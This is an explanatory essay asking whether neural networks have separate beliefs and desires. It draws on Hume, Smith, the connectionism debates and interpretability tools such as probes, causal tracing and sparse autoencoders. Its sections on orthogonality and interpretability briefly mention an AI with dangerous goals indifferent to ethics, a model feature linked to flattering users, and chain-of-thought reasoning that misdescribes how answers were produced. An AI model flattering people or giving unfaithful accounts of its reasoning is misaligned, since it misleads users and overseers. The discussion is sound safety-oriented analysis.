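# Do trained neural networks have separate beliefs and desires?

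## What is the Humean picture of the mind, and what has been built on it?

The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, is the view that action needs both a belief and a desire, and that no belief by itself produces or requires a desire. A belief here is a state that represents how things are, and a desire is a state that moves its owner towards some outcome. The theory is probably still the dominant view of how motivation works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006).

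Two claims in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing harm, rely on the Humean picture. One is that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and the other is that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Both claims are about minds in general, but the AI systems people now use are neural networks, which store their knowledge and any goals they have in the same set of numbers and often learn both from the same human text. Whether the Humean picture fits such systems is far from obvious, and depends a good deal on which version of the picture is meant.

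### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacked the old idea that reason and passion compete to control a person's actions and that virtue means following reason. He thought the two could not conflict, because reason alone cannot move anyone to act and so cannot oppose a passion.

Hume thought that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or finds out what causes what, and that neither can motivate action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic only tells him what sum he needs. Similarly, learning that a cause and an effect are connected wouldn't move us to act if we cared about neither. Hume concluded that reason can't restrain a passion either. To do so, it would have to produce an opposing impulse,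 and anything that can do that could also start an action by itself, which reason can't. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued, more radically, that a passion represents nothing. He wrote that being angry no more refers to some other thing than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He took truth to be a matter of a copy matching its original, so a passion, which copies nothing, can't conflict with the truth. It is therefore no mistake in reasoning to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." Modern Humeans have mostly kept that conclusion but dropped this argument for it, because a desire for coffee does seem to be about coffee.

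Hume accepted that beliefs have a great deal of influence on desires. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it tastes foul, I stop wanting it at once. I still have the liking for good flavours that made me want the fruit in the first place. So the fact that people's desires change when their beliefs change is not evidence against him. He also warned that some desires, such as kindness to children or a general preference for good over evil, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Someone who reports having acted on a belief alone may have failed to notice the desire.

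### Smith's version and direction of fit

Michael Smith gave the standard modern version in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He defended the view that a motivating reason always consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will help bring it about. A motivating reason is whatever in a person's psychology explains why she did something, which may be quite different from what would justify it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the difference with a man standing on somebody's foot. The man has every reason to get off, but he stays because he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts.

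Suppose a woman leaves work early to go to the pharmacy because she wants cough medicine for her son and believes that the pharmacy shuts at six. She would stay at her desk if she didn't want the medicine, and she would have no reason to hurry if she didn't have that belief. A colleague can share her belief and stay at work because nobody in his house is ill. Another colleague, who owes the pharmacist money and wants to avoid him, might use the same belief to time his walk home for half past six.

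Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, an idea that philosophers usually trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move an agent to change the world. Smith wanted a definition without the word "should", so in his later book *The Moral Problem* he defined the two by what they tend to do. Law (2007) quotes and criticises this passage in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. For any state of affairs p, a belief that p tends to disappear when the agent perceives that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception and to dispose the agent to make p true. If the woman arrives to find the shutters down, she stops believing that the shop is open, but her desire for the medicine remains and leads her to look for another shop.

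Smith's main argument is that, given this distinction, every motivating reason includes a desire. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and a state with that direction of fit is a desire.

Law thinks Smith's definition fails. People who are afraid of heights can go on believing that they will fall while looking at the solid floor beneath them. Desires sometimes fade once people see that they won't get what they want. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health better than men did, though it was no better, apparently because they had stopped hoping for good care. These cases could be malfunctions, but his best example is harder to explain that way. A teacher draws two lines of equal length on the board, measures them, and adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion,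 which make one line look longer. She now perceives the lines as unequal but rightly goes on believing that they are equal. At the least, Smith's definition needs to refer to the evidence as a whole instead of a single perception. The repaired definition still identifies a belief by how it behaves rather than by how it feels, which is useful for anyone looking for beliefs in a machine.

### Distinct existences

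The Humean claim that matters most for AI is that any set of beliefs could go with any set of desires, because beliefs and desires are, in Hume's phrase, distinct existences. Particular beliefs and desires may still go together nearly all the time. If you believe the building is on fire, you will want to get out, and as Law points out, Humeans accept that the link may be so quick and strong that you couldn't break it if you tried. They deny only that the link is necessary. So nobody can refute them just by finding that certain beliefs and desires occur together in every person or network examined so far.

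Humeans disagree about how far the theory reaches. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, strengthens Smith's claim that action requires desire by adding that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Smith's theory leaves open whether reasoning from beliefs alone could create a new desire, and Sinhababu objects that if it could, reason would be the master of desire after all. But his view is more modest than that of Humeans who take the theory to be true by definition of any agent that acts. He takes it to be a fact about human psychology and thinks that agents with a different make-up are possible.

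Sinhababu's modest version of the theory still supports the AI safety claim that some possible mind would ignore a given argument. It is enough that one Humean mind could exist, and Sinhababu thinks humans have such minds. But his version doesn't support any inference about a particular machine. If the theory is a fact about humans, somebody has to check whether it is also true of a network that came about in a completely different way.

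### Besires and beliefs that motivate

Moral judgments are hard to fit into the Humean picture. Someone who judges that cruelty is wrong seems to be expressing a belief. She also seems to be moved, at least a little, to avoid cruelty, and we would doubt her sincerity if she weren't. Some philosophers accept that no belief can motivate on its own and conclude that moral judgments aren't beliefs. Others who accept this conclude that the motivation comes from a separate desire to do what is right. Anti-Humeans conclude instead that some beliefs can motivate on their own.

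One way to hold this view is to accept besires, J. E. J. Altham's 1987 word for single states that are both beliefs and desires. Thomas Nagel argued instead that when a person sees that she has reason to do something, that recognition explains both her wanting to do it and her doing it. We can always say that she must have wanted to do it, but this adds nothing to the explanation. John McDowell compared virtue to a kind of perception. *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu 2016), which argues against McDowell's view, describes it as the view that virtuous people recognise what a situation calls for through a capacity that doesn't include desire. It would follow that somebody who stays unmoved hasn't fully seen what the virtuous person sees. Humeans often point to two people who both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, only one of whom gives. An anti-Humean can answer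 that the two differ in some further belief, or that a competing motive kept one of them from giving.

Smith argued that besires are incoherent because the same state would have to both vanish and persist given the same evidence. I don't think many of his critics have found this convincing, and Holton explains why it fails. The belief that racism is wrong responds to evidence about whether racism is wrong, while the accompanying desire is for there to be less racism. These contents differ, so one state could have both without contradiction. Margaret Little had made much the same reply in 1997. Holton thinks Smith can then only appeal to Ockham's razor and argue that we shouldn't posit besires because we can explain everything without them.

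*Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* makes an argument that seems more promising. It argues that when a person's bodily condition changes, the belief can last while the desire disappears, so the two must have been separate states all along. Whether this happens in every case is partly a question of fact, but it is unclear how much of the broader dispute facts could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the dispute is about the concepts of belief and desire or about how people work. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit's reply to Smith in the journal *Mind*, argued that Smith had missed the central issue altogether.

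John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that much of the argument had no substance. In *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* (1989), an unfinished draft, he imagined a program that reasons in logic and keeps a list of sentences that count as its beliefs. Whenever a sentence of the form "decide to do x" appears on the list, the program does x. If its only rule about action is that an empty stomach implies deciding to eat, the program eats without wanting anything. But that rule can be split in two, so that an empty stomach, given certain other conditions, implies "want to eat", and "want to eat", given further conditions, implies deciding to eat. The program then has a desire, which is a sentence on its list of beliefs.

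McCarthy concluded that what we call a belief is partly a matter of convenience. A Humean could object that the one-rule program has a reflex and doesn't act for reasons. But the two-rule program is a problem for anyone who expects beliefs and desires to look different inside a system, because it stores "want to eat" as a belief but uses it as a desire. McCarthy granted that this intermediate step might be essential in practice, because it lets the program be hungry without eating.

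### No argument moves every mind

In 2008 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a short essay against the hope that a sufficiently clever AI would reason its way to good behaviour. He argued that for any argument, there is a possible mind that would not accept it. He was writing for people who hoped to find a single moral principle that every AI would be bound to arrive at, and he thought they were wasting their time.

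There are two different ways to support the claim. The Humean way starts from the fact that a listener who follows an argument comes away with new beliefs. If beliefs and desires are distinct, the listener's desires need not change with them. The man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched could learn everything about the suffering involved, and he might agree with all of it and still protect his finger.

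The constructive way doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Minds are physical systems, and an engineer with unlimited patience could build a physical system that responds to any input in any way. If a machine accepts some argument, the engineer could change the part that does the accepting so that the machine rejects it. MinibearRex (2012), in a rerun of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* on the forum LessWrong, passed on a similar summary, which said that since minds are physical processes, one could in theory specify a mind that draws any conclusion from any argument. A related essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, also encourages readers to assume that whatever one mind does, some other possible mind does differently.

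Only the Humean support requires beliefs and desires to be separate. The constructive support would hold even if every human belief were a besire. It also applies much more widely, because a machine can reject a proof in arithmetic as easily as a plea for mercy. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a later post, says that Yudkowsky meant his claim this broadly all along, and criticizes people who had started citing it as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that some moral judgments are objectively true. If the claim holds for arithmetic too, it can hardly show that morality is less objective than arithmetic.

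But the constructive support is easy to provide and establishes little. A machine that answers "no" to everything is unmoved by every argument, and it is harmless. The construction doesn't show that a mind which rejects an argument will be any good at reasoning about other things. The Humean support would allow for a mind that understands the argument perfectly, has no gap in its knowledge, and still doesn't care. That is the kind of mind people concerned about AI have reason to fear.

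### Weak and strong orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki page he edited with others for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

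Weak orthogonality is the claim that agents of any intelligence with almost any goal can exist. The "almost" excludes goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Strong orthogonality is the claim that giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another, apart from how hard the goal is to pursue. In the wiki's phrase, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". On this view, a paperclip maximiser would not need to be twisted, inefficient or blind to some truth about itself.

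Yudkowsky explains strong orthogonality with a hypothetical bribe. If aliens offered us enormous wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would look for plans that lead to many paperclips, and we'd remember to eat and to keep the factories running. If we can do that for pay, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to do it at least as well. Strong orthogonality would be false if such an agent had to be less intelligent than a superintelligence hired to do the same job, for instance because it could only keep its goal by never noticing how pointless paperclips are.

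Neither form predicts what kind of AI anyone will build, or implies that every design can take every goal. The wiki gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory data, including any reward signal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word "orthogonality" is misleading because many people hear it as "uncorrelated". They then move from the claim that a capable AI with terrible goals is possible to the much stronger claim that we are likely to get one.

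Yudkowsky cites Hume's observation that writers on morals slip without explanation from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, which is a different doctrine from the Humean picture of the mind. Yudkowsky says he needs only a weak version of it, that one can answer some plain questions of fact without deciding what is better than what. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is such a question. An agent that ranks plans by the answer never has to consider which plan is good, so it need not have any mistaken opinion about goodness.

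The thesis does contradict one view about motivation, that anything that knows what is right must be moved by that knowledge. Yudkowsky says that few modern philosophers hold this view, and the anti-Humeans above need not hold it. McDowell could be right about virtuous people even if some possible minds understand ethics without being virtuous.

Some of the wiki's other arguments resemble the constructive support for the no-compelling-arguments claim. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible descriptions, and a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. Yudkowsky admits that this argument would work for any property. A more relevant argument is that theorists can write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that leave the goal blank, then fill in any goal they like. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named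 the orthogonality thesis, has likewise said that it doesn't need Hume's theory of motivation. The formulas are good evidence for weak orthogonality. They are weaker evidence for the strong form, because real agents have limited computing power, and the wiki reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals would remain stable in powerful real systems that reflect on themselves. The formulas also let someone swap the agent's goal without changing its knowledge or planning. This property is sometimes called runtime orthogonality, and a trained network may lack it.

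### Some terms from machine learning

Nobody writes a goal into a designated place in a modern neural network. A network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that define those calculations. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they vary from one input to the next.

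Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights a little after each batch of predictions. Post-training is any further training that shapes how the model behaves, for example so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure gives the network's behaviour a score, called a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers also use reinforcement learning by itself to train networks to play games. The reward is a number in the training procedure, and using it to train a network does not by itself show that the finished network contains anything like a desire for reward.

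Researchers have several tools for studying what happens inside a network. A probe is a simple model trained to detect information in a network's activations, such as whether the sentence the network has just processed is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations and see how the network's behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove a component or blank out part of the activations and see what the network can no longer do.

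## What would count as separate beliefs and desires in a neural network?

Researchers can use probes and steering to find beliefs and desires in a network only if they have some idea of what would count as finding them. Philosophers were arguing about this around 1990, when neural networks were small enough for a journal article to print their weights. They asked whether a network could have beliefs at all, and worried more about telling one belief from another than about telling beliefs from desires.

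### One belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of neural network turned out to be the right model of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They started from folk psychology, the everyday theory we use to explain what people do by what they believe, want, hope or fear. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is raining.

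They argued that folk psychology requires propositional modularity, the view that attitudes are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. "Functionally discrete" means that someone can gain or lose one attitude without changing the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but still remember everything else. "Semantically interpretable" means that each attitude has a content, which explains its effects. People who believe that snow makes the train late, and then learn that it has snowed, typically conclude that the train will be late. "Causally active" means that attitudes produce behaviour and other attitudes, and that one can do so while another has no effect. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. If she goes there, then according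 to folk psychology there is a fact about whether she went because of one desire, the other, or both.

Most earlier computer models of memory stored propositions separately. In one common design, each proposition had its own labelled node, linked to the concepts it involved, so a programmer could delete one proposition without changing the others.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network that didn't have separate beliefs. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, with the first eight standing for an animal and the last eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Ten of the training propositions were true and six, such as "Fish have legs", were false. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also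 correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any particular part. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each weight or unit helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's "belief" that dogs have fur played any part in its answer about cats.

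They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks represent that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues thought they shared no network-level feature that would make this the same kind of state in both.

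The widespread differences between the networks don't show how much of Network A would have to change for it to learn about fish eggs. Network B was trained separately, not made by adding one fact to Network A. Two training runs can produce quite different weights even from the same data, if they start from different random numbers.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion was also conditional on human memory working like Network A, and they took no position on whether it does. If it does, they claimed, beliefs will turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought made things hot. They pointed out that anyone who finds this absurd can use the same argument to reject the networks as models of human memory.

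They said that their argument extends easily to desires, but a network can pass the 1990 test of propositional modularity without having the Humean separation, and the reverse is also possible. A machine could have two networks like Network A, one storing all its beliefs in a jumble and the other all its desires. Nobody could delete a single belief, but the beliefs would still be stored apart from the desires. McCarthy's one-rule program, which eats whenever "stomach empty" is on its list, has discrete beliefs but no separate desire.

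### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Critics suggested several ways that a trained network might contain discrete beliefs. One was that it might store them in a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the parts of a text across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could still delete a single sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics needed to show that one was likely.

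Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested looking for beliefs in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, and that point could be the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an example of orderly activations in NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk developed one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, with no single unit devoted to either.

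Ramsey and colleagues replied that activations are too short-lived to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you were not thinking about it until now. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only when it is given that proposition as input. Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but they didn't see how one disposition could contribute to an inference while another did not, since the same weights underlie them all.

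In *Dealing in Futures*, Andy Clark saw no reason to deny that a creature believed a mouse was eating sesame seeds if it behaved in ways as complex as ours and a "distinctive subvolume" of its activation space represented that fact. But he thought single networks were unlikely to divide up so neatly. He expected everyday talk of beliefs to describe whole systems of many networks, each handling a fragment of a task that has no everyday name. On this view, when we say what someone believes, we are saying something about her whole range of possible actions and responses.

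Clark still wanted individual beliefs to cause things, and he proposed to test whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the action would have happened without it. If you see a car crash and dial 999, your belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because you wouldn't have called without it, but your belief that cats have fur didn't, because you would have called anyway.

Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* objects to Clark's test with a story about Inspector Clouseau. The butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers from his belief about the train that the butler is lying. Without that belief, he might well have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the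 belief about the train didn't cause his conclusion. Researchers who ablate part of a network have the same problem. If another part takes over, the behaviour continues, and the removed part appears to have had no effect on it.

By this time Stich had come to doubt his own side's conclusion as well. Even if folk psychology says many false things about beliefs, they may still exist, depending on how wrong a theory can be about something while still referring to it. If a few mistakes are enough to prevent reference, hardly anything that our current theories mention exists, but if a theory can refer despite any number of mistakes, then phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich thought that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, and that the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false. This suggests asking the more modest question of which functions of beliefs and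 desires a network's states perform.

The philosopher Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected the 1990 argument at an earlier step. She accepted that many networks have no discrete part for each proposition, but denied that a representation needs a discrete part to cause anything. She gave the example of the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. People still accept that the gene causes the disease. She also cited a simple network built by Forster and Saidel, in which one could add or delete a single representation even though it was spread across the network.

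On Egan's view, folk psychology requires only that people have inner states with contents and certain typical causes and effects. For example, someone who wants something and believes that an action is the only way to get it will take that action, other things being equal. Folk psychology leaves open how the brain does this. Children understand beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, though there is no evidence that they have any opinion about cognitive architecture. But Egan also thinks that behaviour alone isn't enough for having beliefs and desires. If Martian scientists operated a robot by remote control so that it behaved exactly like a person, its behaviour still wouldn't come from beliefs or desires of its own.

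Egan seems right that tangled weights don't show that a network lacks beliefs. But this reply does little to help someone who wants to know what an AI system is aiming at, or to change it. That person is like a doctor who wants to repair a gene and has to find its chemical structure, however arbitrary that structure looks to a biochemist.

### Reading attitudes out of a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to explain AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes. He proposes as a long-term goal a "thought log", a running list of everything important that a system believes, wants or intends. A log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it gives a certain queen move an 80% chance of winning, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

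Such a log would need to record attitudes as well as topics. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

Chalmers doesn't think any of this requires sentence-like representations inside the network, or an architecture built around beliefs and desires. He places active attitudes, such as a judgment the system is making now, in the activations, and lasting attitudes in the weights. He also uses "goal" and "model" in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70.

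Researchers can work out what a state represents from its causes or its effects, and Chalmers thinks they will often need both. For example, a unit that becomes active whenever there is a cat in the picture carries information about cats, and if amplifying it makes the system look for cats, that is evidence from its effects. These two kinds of evidence resemble the two directions of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so we can look for a state that varies with the facts, but a desire may be for something that has never happened, so we mostly have to look at what it makes the system do.

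Existing methods do much better with beliefs. Causal tracing comes closest to the hidden code of 1990. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the start of a sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". When they restored the original activations one place at a time, those in certain middle layers did the most to bring the answer back. By adjusting those layers, researchers can make the model say that the tower is in Rome, and the model will then advise visitors to fly to Rome. This is a bit like Henry losing one belief about his car keys. But when asked what tower Rome has, the edited model doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so it is doubtful that it has simply acquired a new belief.

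In one of the clearer successes for probes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares had black or white pieces. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers takes this as good evidence that the network represents the board, because the activations contain the information and the network uses it.

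He doesn't see how to do the same for goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples labeled with the right answers. They can get these for Othello by looking at where the pieces are on the board, but they have no similar way to check what the network wants. They could use a model's choices as the labels and search for a preference vector, a direction in its activations that tracks which options it picks. But they would then have to show that this direction represents a preference and not a belief about which option is better.

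*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem when inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. We can safely guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then work out what it believes from what it does, but with a language model we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs.

Two other methods might eventually do better. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one that the AI company Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of these represent concepts, and a concept alone is neither a belief nor a desire. Chalmers notes that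 one feature was active when the model flattered people, but this could reflect a habit rather than a goal that the model represents. The other method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers. This reasoning is in whole sentences and can mention goals explicitly, but it is often unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the process that produced the answer.

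### Which theories need separate parts

Whether a network must have separate parts for beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories of belief and desire to AI systems to find out whether things can go well or badly for those systems.

According to dispositional theories, to have a belief or desire is to be disposed to behave and think in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, a system's beliefs and desires have to be identified together. Neither definition refers to internal parts, so a network could have distinct beliefs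 and desires in this sense even if every weight contributed to all of them.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended similar theories, called interpretationist, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best rational sense of what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies whether beliefs and desires can predict what language models do in decision problems, but sets aside whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models. Even so, interpretationism cannot guarantee a unique answer about what a model believes and desires, because different pairs of beliefs and desires may predict the same actions.

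A few philosophers add consciousness to the requirements. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If networks can't feel anything, they would have no desires on this theory, even if they had beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty and take no pleasure in it.

Representationalism, probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, does require internal parts. It says that to believe or desire something is to have an internal item, a vehicle, with the right content and causal powers. Jerry Fodor's version also requires that the generalisations of everyday psychology be mostly true of the system. Network A, at least as Ramsey and colleagues describe it, has no lasting vehicle for any one proposition. But representationalism doesn't rule out besires, in which one vehicle serves as both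 a belief and a desire, unless one adds the Humean theory.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI systems, called language agents, meet even the representationalist's requirements. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan but keeps its memories and goals in text files. Park and colleagues (2023) put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Its goal was an English sentence in a file, and that sentence helped cause its behavior.

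Two complications make this separation less clean than it looks. First, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count a sentence in the agent's memory as a belief, and also as a desire if it begins "You desire that". By this standard, the sentence about the party is both a desire for a party and a belief that the agent has that desire. As with McCarthy's "want to eat", the desire is stored as a line in a list of beliefs. Second, the language model that reads the file and makes the plans has knowledge and tendencies from its own training. Changing the file changes the agent's official goal, but doesn't separate any beliefs and desires there may be in the model's weights.

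### Four tests

"Separate" can thus mean at least four things, and a network may be separable in one of these senses and entangled in another.

| Beliefs and desires are separable | if | A system that passes | A system that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| by role | some states work as beliefs, others work as desires, and no state does both jobs | A thermostat has one state for the room's temperature and another for the temperature it aims at | In McCarthy's one-rule program, the belief that its stomach is empty makes it eat |
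| in read-out | a researcher can measure either one without the other distorting the result | A probe finds the pieces on a board equally well whether the network plays to win or to lose | A probe for "this food is safe" also responds when the system merely wants the food |
| under intervention | a researcher can change either one in the finished system and leave the other as it was | Someone changes the Smallville agent's goal from a party to a funeral, and it still remembers its neighbours | A steering vector that makes a chatbot keener to please also makes it worse at telling true statements from false ones |
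| in training | a developer can change either one by further training, or by training afresh, and leave the other as it was | A model learns last night's football results and keeps all its preferences | A model that learns to value loyalty also comes to believe that loyal people live longer |

The last two tests concern what a system wants for its own sake. If a model that wants to help people stops recommending a drug when it learns that the drug is dangerous, its beliefs and desires can still be separate, as with Hume's fruit. Runtime orthogonality covers the half of the intervention test that swaps the goal. The other half changes the beliefs and keeps the goal.

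Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the next. Suppose a network converts the description of a bet directly into a single number, the probability of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. A 0.5 probability of winning a prize worth 10 gives 5, and so does a 0.25 probability of winning a prize worth 20. The network's choices over many bets might make the most sense if we credit it with separate beliefs and desires, so an interpretationist could say that it passes the test of role. But nobody could recover the probability or the value from a 5 in its activations.

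Even when a researcher can read a belief and a desire separately from a network's activations, changing one may change the other. Suppose that two activations are x and y, that x measures how strongly the network believes something, and that x + y measures how strongly it wants something else. The researcher can read off both strengths exactly, but if she strengthens the belief by adding 1 to x, she strengthens the desire by the same amount. She could prevent this by also subtracting 1 from y. The two readings would then move separately, but whether the network's behaviour changes with them would still depend on what its later layers do with x and y.

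Even if interventions can change a network's beliefs and desires separately, training may not. A researcher can pick a steering vector because it has only one effect, but a training procedure adjusts any weights that improve the score, and these may affect beliefs and desires together. Conversely, a developer might be able to train new networks with any combination of beliefs and desires she liked, but be unable to edit the finished networks.

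Hume's claim needs only the first test. If any set of beliefs could be combined with any set of desires, then beliefs and desires must be different states, and for each combination there must be some possible mind that has it. The claim could be true even if no one could read that mind or produce it by editing or retraining an existing one.

As a result, we learn more about Hume's claim from successes than from failures. If a researcher swaps a network's goal and its beliefs stay the same, she has shown that those beliefs can go with either goal. If she fails, she may have learned something about that network or her method, but nothing that a Humean has to deny. A network that failed the test of role would be a bigger problem for Humeans, since it would act on states that their theory rules out. But someone who has to make a particular AI system safe needs more than the first test. She needs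 to read the system's goals to know whether they are dangerous and, if they are, to change them without ruining its knowledge.

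## Can behaviour alone tell an agent's beliefs from its desires?

If an AI system's choices revealed its goals, researchers could learn those goals without searching its activations. Economists already infer what people want from what they buy. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, seems to show how to infer both beliefs and desires from choices.

Decision theorists represent an agent's beliefs by probabilities and its desires by utilities, which measure how much it values each result. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. This resembles the Humean picture with numbers added. But even many choices may not be enough to work out both the probabilities and the utilities, because different pairs of them can lead to exactly the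 same choices.

### Trading probability for utility

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 1/2. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Ben thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but he cares half as much as Ann about anything that happens in the rain.

| | Probability of rain | Taking it: rain, dry | Leaving it: rain, dry | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
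|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | 10/3 | 8/3 |

Ann and Ben both take the umbrella. Ben's expected utility for any action whose result depends on the weather is two thirds of Ann's, so he would always make the same choice as she does.

The trick works for any number of possible states of the world. Multiply the probability of each state s by a positive weight w(s), and divide every utility in that state by the same weight. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, so the weights cancel. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we divide them all by their total, Z. That shrinks or stretches the expected utility of every action by the same factor and leaves their order alone:

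P′(s) = w(s)P(s)/Z and u′(result, s) = u(result, s)/w(s), so EU′ = EU/Z.

Ben's weights are 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, which makes Z equal to 3/2. Someone who is 99% sure of rain and divides all of Ann's utilities in the rain by 99 would also take the umbrella. The only beliefs we can't change in this way are certainties, because a probability of 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0.

We can't tell Ann from Ben by their bets either. Given a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry, Ann won't mind which she gets. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but he would enjoy the prize half as much in the rain, so he won't mind which he gets either.

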